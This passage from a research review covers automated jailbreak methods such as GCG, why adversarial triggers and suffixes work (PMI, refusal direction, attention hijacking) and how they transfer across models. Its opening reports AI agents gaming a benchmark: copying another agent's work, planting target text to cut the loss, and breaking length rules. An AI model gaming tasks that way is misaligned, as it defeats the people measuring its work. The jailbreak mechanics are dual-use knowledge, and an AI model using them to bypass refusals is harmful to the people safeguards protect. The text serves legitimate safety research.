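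Even in these runs, the agents could find earlier work online. Claude Opus 4.6 found a published improvement to GCG and downloaded a second, smaller model to use it. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. At one point it noticed a Claude agent running on the same machines, looked at that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point. Having no earlier work to draw on may therefore reduce the agents' performance more than the table shows.

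### Discovery or recombination?

*Claudini* traced where each new algorithm came from and found that most progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. In one run, Claude combined TAO-Attack's way of ranking tokens by direction with another method's way of smoothing the gradient over several rounds. The few new ideas mostly helped a search escape when it got stuck, for example by changing some tokens at random after a period without improvement. One of these ideas, iterated local search, was already a standard technique in other kinds of optimisation.

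The researchers think their set-up may partly explain the agents' weak results. The agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a person could examine a half-finished idea and see why it was failing. The researchers therefore regard the results as a lower limit on what such agents can do. The agents they tested are also no longer the strongest available.

Some of the agents' more original ideas were not real improvements. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 put the target text into the starting input, which was possible because the input was longer than the target. This gave a very low loss without improving the search, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to make the suffix longer than the rules allowed.

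Prompt-writing methods similarly depend on earlier work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their new templates often share expressions and structure with the old ones, and that completely new attack patterns remain hard to find. AutoDAN's near-identical results suggest the same problem.

Gradient search provides the best evidence that automated attacks can discover new prompts. No person would have thought of putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a film review, and no earlier attack contained it. Gradient search can find text that nobody has written because it doesn't have to imitate human writing. Language models that write attacks can also do this in principle, but their training makes them more likely to produce familiar language.

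Some results also go beyond the starting material, which is some evidence of discovery. Yu and colleagues' program started from the five best human templates and produced new ones that succeeded on all 46 questions where every human template had failed. The wording and the result were new, but the technique may not have been, so this may not count as discovery if discovery requires a new technique.

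None of these studies tests an attacking model that has never seen human persuasion, and such a model could hardly write a readable prompt. So they can measure how much a list of tactics, a set of templates or a library of code adds, but not what automation would achieve without any human knowledge.

Attacks that only recombine existing material are still a problem for developers. Yu and colleagues describe a human-written template that worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next, after OpenAI had improved the model's refusals. When the researchers added some text to the beginning of the template, it worked on both versions.

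## How far each kind of prompt can be interpreted

Anyone can see whether a prompt is readable, but finding out why it works takes experiments. Researchers have compared prompts with the model's training data, changed them one token at a time, and measured what happens inside the model. Some unreadable triggers have simple explanations, and the obvious explanation for a readable jailbreak has often not been tested.

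### Triggers that exploit shortcuts

In their 2019 work on universal triggers, Wallace and colleagues looked for an explanation in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. They measured how strongly each word in the second sentences is associated with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Here p(word, label) is the probability that the word and the label occur together. PMI is zero if they occur together as often as expected by chance. Suppose a third of all pairs have the label "contradiction" and a certain word appears in 3 pairs out of every 1,000. By chance, about 1 of those 3 would be a contradiction. If an average of 2.7 per 1,000 pairs actually are, the PMI is log 2.7, or about 1. The researchers first added 100 to every count to stop very rare words from topping the ranking by luck.

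"Nobody", the best trigger for making the model answer "contradiction", also had the highest PMI with that label of any word in the dataset. "Sleeping", "nothing" and "sleeps", which the search also found, ranked above 99.8% of words. The researchers then took words directly from the top of the ranking, without searching. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to the start of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.5% to 2.3%, 1.5% or 3.8% respectively. This strongly supports the explanation, because it correctly predicted new triggers.

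The explanation does not cover every trigger, since "adoptive", a trigger for the "neutral" label, ranked above only 27% of words. Other researchers had already found these biases by counting words, so the triggers confirmed a known flaw. Wallace and colleagues suspect that a different bias explains why triggers rarely made a model answer "entailment". Models tend to give that answer when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't match the words of every first sentence.

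Word association explained much less about the question-answering triggers, which surround a planted answer with other words. The researchers took the four words on each side of every correct answer in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and calculated their PMI with each type of question. The "why" trigger contains "because", the word most associated with the position before an answer to a "why" question. But the "who" trigger contains "how", which never occurs just before the answer to a "who" question. They also built triggers from high-PMI words and kept the best of 20 random combinations for each type of question. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer.

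| Question | Planted answer alone | With high-PMI words | With words from gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

In another test, the researchers cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and applied the triggers again. The success rate rose to 100% for "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% for "why" questions. The model had learned to pick an answer of the right type, such as a date for "when", and the planted answer was of that type. The rest of the question had made the attack less likely to succeed. The "where" trigger also stayed about as effective, at 49.2%, when only its planted answer was changed from "new york" to "los angeles", which is what type matching would predict.

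Type matching does not explain why the surrounding words matter so much. Shuffling those words in a second set of triggers reduced the average success rate from 42.9% to 34.8% for "where" questions and from 31.6% to 1.7% for "why" questions.

### The unexplained GPT-2 trigger

Wallace and colleagues called their GPT-2 trigger nonsensical and did not explain it. The trigger ends with the name of a racial group, but the name alone rarely led GPT-2 to write racist statements. Of 100 texts that GPT-2 wrote after the full trigger, 63 contained explicitly racist statements, compared with 2 of 100 after the name alone.

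Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, tested the same trigger on OPT-350M, a similar text generator. Deleting tokens from the left made racist output less frequent. Six of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words still produced coherent racist text, and the group's name came last in five of those six. When the researchers replaced the name with each of 100 random English words, only five led to offensive text. These tests show which parts of the trigger matter but don't explain why they do.

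Subhash and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They averaged GPT-2's internal representations of the tokens in each text to get one point per text. The trigger's point lay close to those of the racist sentences that the search had used as examples and far from those of positive sentences about racial groups. They suggest that a trigger works like a rough summary of the text it makes the model write.

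The evidence is weak that triggers work because their representations are close to those of the text they produce, and nobody has shown that the closeness causes the effect. If a trigger makes racist text likely to follow, its representation would probably resemble that of racist text anyway, so the closeness may only be another sign of the effect. Two other triggers, about vaccines and a flat Earth, lay close to sentences on both sides of each argument, and the model's output also took both sides.

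### Nonsense that works like a sentence

Researchers have also studied gibberish that has a harmless effect, because they can compare it with an ordinary prompt that has the same effect. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, had a model write 100 replies to an ordinary prompt, then used GCG to find a different prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

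distance = average, over replies to the original prompt, of [log P(reply | original) − log P(reply | new prompt)]

The distance is zero if each reply is as likely after one prompt as after the other. One of the original prompts asked the model to describe how stars form. GPT-4, given only the replies, guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a distance of 16.3 from the original. GCG's version, which ends in "cation of stars efect", had a distance of 4.4. With natural logarithms, the original's replies are typically about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's version than after the original, and about 80 times less probable after GCG's.

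In tests on 100 prompts with Vicuna 7B, GCG started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt and produced gibberish that, 92% of the time, was closer to the original in effect than the guess was. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, it did only about as well as GPT-4. Penalising improbable text made the results more readable but less similar to the original in effect. The comparison favours gibberish, because GCG directly optimised the distance from the original, while GPT-4 only had to suggest a plausible prompt. A good paraphrase can also slightly change the wording of the replies, which increases the distance even if the meaning stays the same.

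Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues examined which tokens in such prompts matter in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024). They collected 208 ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, a model trained only to predict text, write exactly the same continuation as an ordinary passage did. They then deleted tokens as long as the continuation stayed the same, and they could remove at least one from 73% of the prompts. The search had to fill all ten positions, so some of the tokens were probably padding.

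They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. For 76% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The average number of working substitutes was 303 but the median was only 15, because some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with few substitutes, usually close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace, and it usually led naturally into the continuation.

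Keywords seem to contribute something like their ordinary meaning. One garbled prompt containing "Phoenix" made the model write about the largest city in Arizona. When the researchers changed "Phoenix" to "Toronto", the model wrote "Canada" instead of "Arizona". Token order also mattered, since shuffling every token except the last usually destroyed the continuation.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also checked whether people could recognise the important tokens. The tokens that the four researchers marked as important had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. So the prompts are partly interpretable, although the annotators were experts who could see the continuation as they worked. Predicting the effect of an unfamiliar garbled prompt would be much harder.

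Melamed and colleagues reached a seemingly different conclusion about replacing tokens. They expected many of the strange tokens to be unimportant, but replacing a token with an "unknown" marker generally changed the effect of the gibberish more than that of the original prompts. The two results are compatible because a token with 15 working substitutes among 10,000 will nearly always look essential to someone who tries only one replacement. Melamed and colleagues also measured changes in the probabilities of many replies, whereas the other team checked whether one continuation stayed the same.

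Ordinary text behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the natural passages without changing what the model wrote next, and the last token was again the most important. This suggests that garbled prompts work through the model's normal way of processing text, which relies less on grammar than human reading does.

### What a model recovers from garbled text

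Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for garbled versions of whole passages. They started by shuffling a passage's words and inserting exclamation marks, then used a gradient search to make the text easier for two small models to turn back into the original. To test whether other models could use the result, they asked ordinary questions about passages on invented subjects, which a model could not answer from memory, and about 100 simple maths problems. These are the results for GPT-4o, which the search had not used:

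| Version of the passage | Questions on invented subjects | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 95% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 61% | 25% |
| After the search | 88% | 53% |

The shuffled version is an important control because GPT-4o could answer many of the questions about invented subjects just by spotting keywords. The search raised its accuracy well above that level, but GPT-4o still failed nearly half of the maths problems, where the relations between words matter more.

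To see how models interpret garbled text, the researchers removed one token at a time and measured how much Llama 3 8B's final representation changed. Removing tokens from the original passage generally changed it more than removing the added noise. The model's representation of the garbled text also became more like that of the original as it processed the question, so it seems to rely partly on the question to determine how the words fit together. In a few examples, the words that the researchers decoded from the middle layers were partly back in their original order.

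All of these garbled passages still contained words from the original, and the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues prevented the search from using those words. The study is therefore good evidence that models can make sense of disordered, noisy text, but weak evidence that they share a hidden language. It also reveals little about the meaning of jailbreak suffixes, because the garbled passages were made to preserve the meaning of an original text. A GCG suffix has no original, and the search only requires it to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

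### The refusal direction

Changing tokens shows which parts of a prompt matter. To see how they affect a refusal, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it calculates for each token and updates at every layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave each of 13 chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens that come between the user's instruction and the model's reply. At each layer and position, they calculated

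refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

They then used further instructions to choose the layer and position whose direction had the most control over refusal.

Suppose activations contained only two numbers and the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, was (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) would contain 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units of the refusal direction. If a suffix changed the activation to (2, −1), only 0.4 units would remain, and the model would be less likely to refuse.

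A direction computed as a difference between averages could just be a by-product of refusal, so the researchers tested whether it affects refusal in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from every activation sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". These results are strong evidence that the direction helps control refusal.

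Arditi and colleagues then examined one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal direction was strongly active on harmful requests alone, and it stayed active when they added a random suffix of the same length. The adversarial suffix reduced this activation almost to the level for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally draw on the tokens of the request, but with the adversarial suffix they drew mostly on the suffix. This suggests how an unreadable suffix can prevent a refusal, although the researchers note that they tested only one suffix on one small model.

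The name "refusal direction" may also be misleading. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Yet steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between more refusals overall and more refusals of reasonable requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and others, who found families of directions that control refusal, and by Zhao and others, who found that harmfulness and refusal have separate signals.

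A single refusal direction is still a practical way to measure whether a prompt weakens refusal, even if refusal involves more than one direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) calculated this direction for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checked it by adding and removing it.

### How strong suffixes dominate attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied far more suffixes to find out what the strongest ones had in common. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, using a single request each time, and tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

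The researchers first took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens just before the reply. Nearly all of the jailbreaks then failed. This could have happened just because the model no longer began by agreeing, so they wrote the agreeable opening into the reply and repeated the test. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks. The suffix therefore does more than produce the opening that GCG optimised for.

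They also tried the reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request and copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the prompt text had not changed. The two tests show that much of the suffix's effect occurs at a few tokens.

To measure how much the suffix contributes there, the researchers used a dominance score:

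dominance = (suffix's contribution · total attention output) / (length of total attention output)²

If the total output is (4, 3) and the suffix contributes (3, 3), the suffix's dominance is (12 + 9)/25, or 0.84. The other tokens contribute (1, 0), so their dominance is 0.16. In the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix in the comparison, which included random text, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. The harmful request contributed correspondingly less.

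Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher dominance, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The relationship also held among attempts that the model refused, so high dominance is not simply a result of success. The correlation is only moderate, so dominance can't be the only thing that makes a suffix strong.

Changing the suffix's dominance also changed its success rate. When the researchers made GCG favour suffixes that received more attention, the average suffix worked on 20.9% of the requests instead of 11.2%. When they weakened the 1% of connections carrying the most attention from the user's text to the template tokens, the success rate on a difficult set of GCG prompts fell from 60.0% to 9.3%. The effects were in the same direction on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B.

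These experiments give the best available explanation of how GCG suffixes work, but they don't explain the choice of tokens. The dominance score measures the size of the suffix's contribution, not its content. Ben-Tov and colleagues say that how this relates to the refusal direction still needs study. People still can't tell whether a new suffix will work by reading it, but with access to the weights they could make a reasonable guess without generating a reply.

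### Do hand-written prompts work for the reasons people give?

People who write a prompt by hand can usually describe their strategy, such as inventing a character who has no rules, but that description is a hypothesis about why the prompt works on the model. A role-play prompt may succeed because of the role-play, or because of its length, its formatting or a demand that the reply begin in a certain way.

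A researcher can test a hypothesis about why a prompt works by rewriting the prompt without the supposed cause. Wei and colleagues did this when they compared an agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* did it by keeping an argument but changing its style. Such tests are easier with readable prompts, because the researcher can see what to change and what to keep. A researcher can delete or shuffle the tokens in a GCG suffix, but can't identify and remove a feature such as an appeal to authority.

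Rewriting still doesn't reveal whether different strategies have different effects inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, investigated this with 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak, mostly from Wei and colleagues' collection. They used four chat models and analysed the types that worked best on each. For every type, they calculated

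jailbreak vector = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it)

using activations from a middle layer at the end of the instruction.

The differences formed clusters by type of jailbreak. On the two Vicuna models, similar strategies also lay near each other, such as prompts with an evil character or prompts that restrict the style of the reply. This is some evidence that the categories people use correspond to something in the model, although the pattern was weaker on the other two models. GCG suffixes also formed a cluster, even though each request had a different suffix and none was readable.

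But the vectors were also similar to each other, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The researchers then subtracted the vectors from the model's activations as it ran on jailbreaks that had worked before. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting the vector for prompts that ban punctuation and long words left only 0.4% of the jailbreaks working, across all the types tested. The GCG vector left none, while a random vector of the same size left 66%. On all four models, no jailbreak vector left more than 14% working on average.

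Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks may work through a similar internal mechanism. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that a role-play prompt and a meaningless suffix have an important effect in common. Every successful jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing, so the vectors could share that effect even if the strategies produce it in different ways.

The researchers also tested one possible cause, that jailbreaks make a request seem less harmful to the model. Most types reduced a measure of this perceived harmfulness, but the size of the reduction did not correspond to their success rates. Prompts that hide the request among poems or unrelated writing tasks tended to reduce it most, yet the poem prompt worked on only 33% of requests on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, a prompt that casts the model as an "evil confidant" worked on 97% of requests with a fairly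 small reduction. These results fit the explanation a person might give, that the poems disguise the request while the role-play gives the model a reason to answer it anyway.

Ball and colleagues calculated their harmfulness direction by subtracting average activations on harmless questions from those on harmful ones at the end of the instruction, which is almost how Arditi and colleagues calculated their refusal direction. A lower harmfulness score could therefore mean that the model no longer represents the request as harmful, or only that it is less likely to refuse. Ball and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the analysis, averaging activations over all the instruction's tokens. They reached similar conclusions, but the reductions were smaller on three of the four models.

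Other studies disagree about what jailbreaks change inside the model. *JailbreakLens* (2024) trained probes to distinguish safe from harmful prompts and found that several kinds of jailbreak made harmful prompts register as safe, with differences between methods in about the last ten layers. In *HARC*, by contrast, the role-play prompt DAN left the harmfulness signal intact. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) questions whether a single direction can describe the change. It found that harmful and harmless activations overlap in most layers, and that jailbreaks move activations outside the region that harmful requests normally occupy, rather than simply to the harmless side. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found subtle, structured changes on top of otherwise normal processing. The studies used different models, layers and tokens, which may account for some of the disagreement.

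### Which method gives which insight

Gradient search is most useful for explaining a model's mistakes when the task is narrow and the training data are available. Wallace and colleagues could count how often "nobody" appeared with each label and then predict other triggers. The same analysis isn't possible for most chat models, because their developers rarely publish the training text and a refusal doesn't depend on one label in a dataset.

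On chat models, the suffixes are more useful for experiments than role-play prompts are. Ben-Tov and colleagues could generate hundreds of suffixes in the same format and attach each to the same requests, so they could compare strong and weak suffixes while changing little else. Such comparisons are harder with role-play prompts, which vary in length, tone and layout.

Hand-written prompts are better than optimised suffixes at suggesting which kinds of request a developer's training has missed. If a role-play prompt works, a developer can write other role-play prompts and test them. A suffix doesn't indicate what to try next, even when researchers know which attention heads it affects.

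Readable prompts from an attacking model have the same advantage and weakness as hand-written ones. PAIR's attacking model writes assessments of its own attempts, which can help the attack even if they are wrong, so they need the same controlled tests as a person's explanation.

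## When adversarial prompts transfer to other inputs and models

An attacker without a commercial model's weights can use a prompt developed on another model only if the prompt transfers. Many experiments test transfer to new models and new inputs at the same time, so when a prompt fails, it is unclear which change was responsible.

### The 2019 triggers

Wallace and colleagues tested whether their triggers transferred to other inputs and to other models. They searched for their question-answering triggers using 2,000 examples, then measured success on a separate set of questions. The "who" trigger, for instance, transferred well, working on 48.3% of 1,109 new questions.

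To test transfer between models, the researchers took triggers made for BiDAF, a small question-answering model, and used them unchanged on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently. One version uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence (ELMo), and the other builds its representation of each word from the word's characters. They then repeated the search on two copies of BiDAF that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer.

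| Question | Search run on | BiDAF (source) | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | One or two models (same trigger) | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | One model | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| Who | Two models | 34.4% | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |
| When | One model | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| When | Two models | 39.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
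| Where | One model | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| Where | Two models | 42.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

Transfer between models was erratic. The "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo version of BiDAF than on the original BiDAF model it was made for, while the "who" trigger barely worked on the ELMo version. Some of the lower success rates may have little to do with the trigger, since the planted answer to "who" questions fooled BiDAF 13.8% of the time on its own.

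Searching on two models improved transfer in seven of the nine cases where it produced a different trigger, and raised the average success rate on the new models from about 15% to 21%. The three triggers that changed were all weaker on BiDAF itself. The first search had evidently overfitted to quirks of one set of weights. A second model with the same design and training data differed enough to rule out some of those quirks.

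Deleting tokens gave further evidence of overfitting. Removing any token made a trigger less effective on BiDAF, but some shortened triggers were much more effective on the ELMo version. The success rate of the "why" trigger rose from 49.7% to 72.9%, and that of the two-model "where" trigger rose from 30.7% to 51.3%. However, the researchers chose which tokens to delete by querying the ELMo version, so these higher rates partly reflect tuning on the target model.

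Single-word triggers for the sentence-pair task transferred much more reliably. The researchers searched for triggers using two models and tested them on a third. Adding "nobody" cut the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%. Shared training data is enough to explain this result. All three models had learned from SNLI, and "nobody" exploits a bias in that dataset, so it should work on any model that has picked up the bias.

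The GPT-2 trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times as large, where 58% of the outputs were explicitly racist, compared with 63% on the original. Subhash and colleagues found that it worked on OPT-350M too. Zou and colleagues cite work by Jones and others in which about half of a set of three-token triggers made on GPT-2 transferred to OpenAI's davinci-002. But all these models were text generators without the safety training of later chat models.

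### GCG suffixes on commercial chatbots

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested whether suffixes optimised on small downloadable models could jailbreak commercial chatbots. They optimised two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and a third on those two models plus Guanaco 7B and 13B, using 25 requests each time. They then tried the suffixes on the commercial chatbots with 388 other requests.

| Success rate (share of 388 requests) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
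|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus a plea for an agreeable opening | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The study's most striking figures come from the bottom row, but there the attacker had up to four tries per request (the fourth suffix was the other three joined together). For PaLM 2, a Google model, the researchers also generated eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful, so the attacker had up to 32 tries per request.

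Adding Guanaco to the search helped greatly on Claude 1 but not on GPT-4. The joined suffix, used on its own, succeeded on 79.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% of those to GPT-4, which more often misinterpreted the long input and responded with a request for clarification.

Running the search for longer could also reduce transfer. In the four-model search, the success rate on the commercial models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models kept slowly decreasing. GCG normally keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, so it may miss one that transfers better.

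Zou and colleagues thought the pattern across companies might come from Vicuna's training. Its developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and research on images had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. To test this, they proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one of their comparisons, suffixes made on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success rate across a group of black-box models. This is only weak support for the idea, because an average over several targets doesn't show whether the gain came from Claude.

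Claude 2's chat interface seemed to filter some messages before they reached the model, which may also have made the model look safer than it was.

One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 despite the suffix, and nearly all of them then worked. It is hard to say how much of that success was due to the suffix.

All five chatbots are long out of date. The researchers also showed their results to the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. The figures are therefore evidence that transfer was possible in 2023, but we can't infer much from them about current models.

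### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how reliable this transfer was. They repeated Zou and colleagues' searches with the same three combinations of source models, made three triggers for each combination, and tried them on 13 models with downloadable weights. They measured

increase = success rate with the trigger − success rate without it

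and counted any negative result as zero. This avoids giving a trigger credit for requests that a model would have answered anyway. In the main comparison, they also tested the triggers on the same 25 requests used to make them, so any loss of success had to come from the change of model.

Vicuna triggers often worked on Guanaco 7B, and triggers from two of the three combinations had some success on MPT-7B-Chat. But the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling-7B-β. Triggers made on the resistant models did not transfer reliably either. Those made on either the 7B or 13B version of Llama 2 Chat failed on the other.

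Developers had trained all the resistant models on preferences between possible answers. Most of the vulnerable models had only learned to imitate example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Meade and colleagues investigated this difference by training three models from the base version of Llama 2 7B. They trained one of them, DistilLlama2, to imitate the replies of Llama 2 7B Chat.

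DistilLlama2, which had learned to refuse from Llama 2 7B Chat, seemed very safe without a trigger. It gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five safety tests, compared with 1.0% for the preference-trained Starling-7B-β. But triggers optimised directly on DistilLlama2 began to work within the first few rounds of the search, whereas Starling and Llama 2 7B Chat were much harder to break.

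Meade and colleagues also looked for the best transfer from 21 combinations of source models. They found almost none to Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling-7B-β, but a good deal to some of the fine-tuned models. Differences in base model can't fully explain this, because Llama 2 7B Chat has the same base model as the three models they trained. But the resistant models and the fine-tuned ones may differ in the amount and kind of safety training they received, so the comparison doesn't prove that preference training caused the resistance. OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference training for safety, also resisted some of the transferred triggers.

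Some of the failures are weak evidence about transfer. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, and two of the three triggers made on Llama 2 13B Chat produced no harmful replies even on the requests and model they were made for, so there was little reason to expect them to work elsewhere.

The title of Meade and colleagues' paper overstates its findings. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, and they acknowledge that triggers which transfer to preference-trained models may exist. They object that most GCG runs don't find a trigger that works on most other models. This is compatible with the results of Zou and colleagues, who used three suffixes and often counted the best of several attempts.

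Triggers transferred much more consistently to new requests. Meade and colleagues took triggers optimised directly on four fine-tuned models and tried them on 25 new requests from the same collection. The average increase was higher than on the original requests for all four models. The triggers also worked on requests for hate speech and questions about controversial subjects, which the search had not included, but they worked less well on a set of 100 questions from Anthropic's training data. All of these requests were similar in length, so the triggers might be weaker on longer ones.

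### What makes a suffix work on other requests

An adversarial suffix may work on one request and fail on another, even on the same model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable properties that predict whether a suffix will transfer. They used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B Chat. They then tested every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 results per model. They used a language model to judge the replies, and in a check its verdicts matched those of human judges 98.65% of the time.

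Suffixes transferred most often on Qwen and least often on Llama 3.2. On every model, some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

The researchers measured three features using the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations associated with refusing. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, they are

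- refusal level of the request = activation on the request alone · r
- push of the suffix = refusal level without the suffix − refusal level with it
- sideways shift = length of the part of the suffix's effect that is perpendicular to r

In the earlier example with r = (0.6, 0.8), a suffix changed the activation from (2, 1) to (2, −1). The refusal level fell from 2 to 0.4, so the push was 1.6. The total change had length 2, so the sideways shift was √(2² − 1.6²) = 1.2.

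They also measured how similar in meaning each new request was to the one the suffix was made for. One might expect a suffix made for a request about fraud to work best on other requests about fraud.

A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changes the odds of success. Suppose a suffix has a 10% chance of working on a new request. The table converts the study's estimates into the chance it would have if one feature were a standard deviation higher, with each feature considered separately:

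| Feature raised | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 60% | 66% | 80% | 29% |
| Sideways shift | 32% | 11% | 58% | 24% |
| Similarity of the requests | 18% | 11% | 17% | 13% |

Push was by far the best predictor. Similarity in meaning made little difference when measured with each model's own activations, and even less when measured with embeddings from a separate model. The request's refusal level, considered alone, mattered only on Vicuna, where requests with a higher level were harder to jailbreak.

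When Ball and colleagues analysed the three refusal-related features together, push remained important on all four models. A high refusal level now reduced the chance of success on Qwen and Llama 2 as well as Vicuna. The sideways shift became less important and had a slightly negative effect on Vicuna and Llama 2. The three features and their interactions explained 50% to 69% of the variation in success on three of the models, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

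Part of this finding is nearly circular, because a jailbreak has to prevent a refusal and push measures how far the refusal signal falls. The finding is still informative because it shows that push matters much more than the subject of the request. Calculating push requires the target model's activations, so a developer could use it to rank suffixes, but an outsider attacking a closed model could not.

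The researchers also changed GCG to favour suffixes with more push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the average success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, while the two strongest settings lowered it below the original rate. Favouring sideways shift raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000. Reporting the best of six settings is likely to show some improvement anyway, but the direction of the change agrees with the statistical results.

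Transfer rates also depend heavily on which suffix a study tests. An ordinary GCG suffix made for one request on Llama 3.2 worked on about one request in 70, while Zou and colleagues' universal suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84% of new requests. The models differ, but Zou and colleagues also optimised their suffix on 25 requests at once.

### Attacks made on harder models

Ball and colleagues then tried suffixes made on Llama 3.2 on Qwen, and vice versa. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the more strongly safety-trained of the two, worked fairly often on Qwen, and push and the refusal level predicted their success much as they had for suffixes made on Qwen itself. Suffixes made on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama 3.2, so there were too few successes to find any pattern.

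One explanation is that breaking a more resistant model takes a stronger suffix, which also works on more models. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, and Llama 3.2 the hardest, so suffixes from any model might work better on Qwen. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing suffixes from several source models on the same target models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) took successful attacks that people made against each model in a public competition and tried them on all the others. Attacks generally worked best on the model they were made for. Those discovered on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred more than most, while OpenAI's smaller o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B were among the easiest targets.

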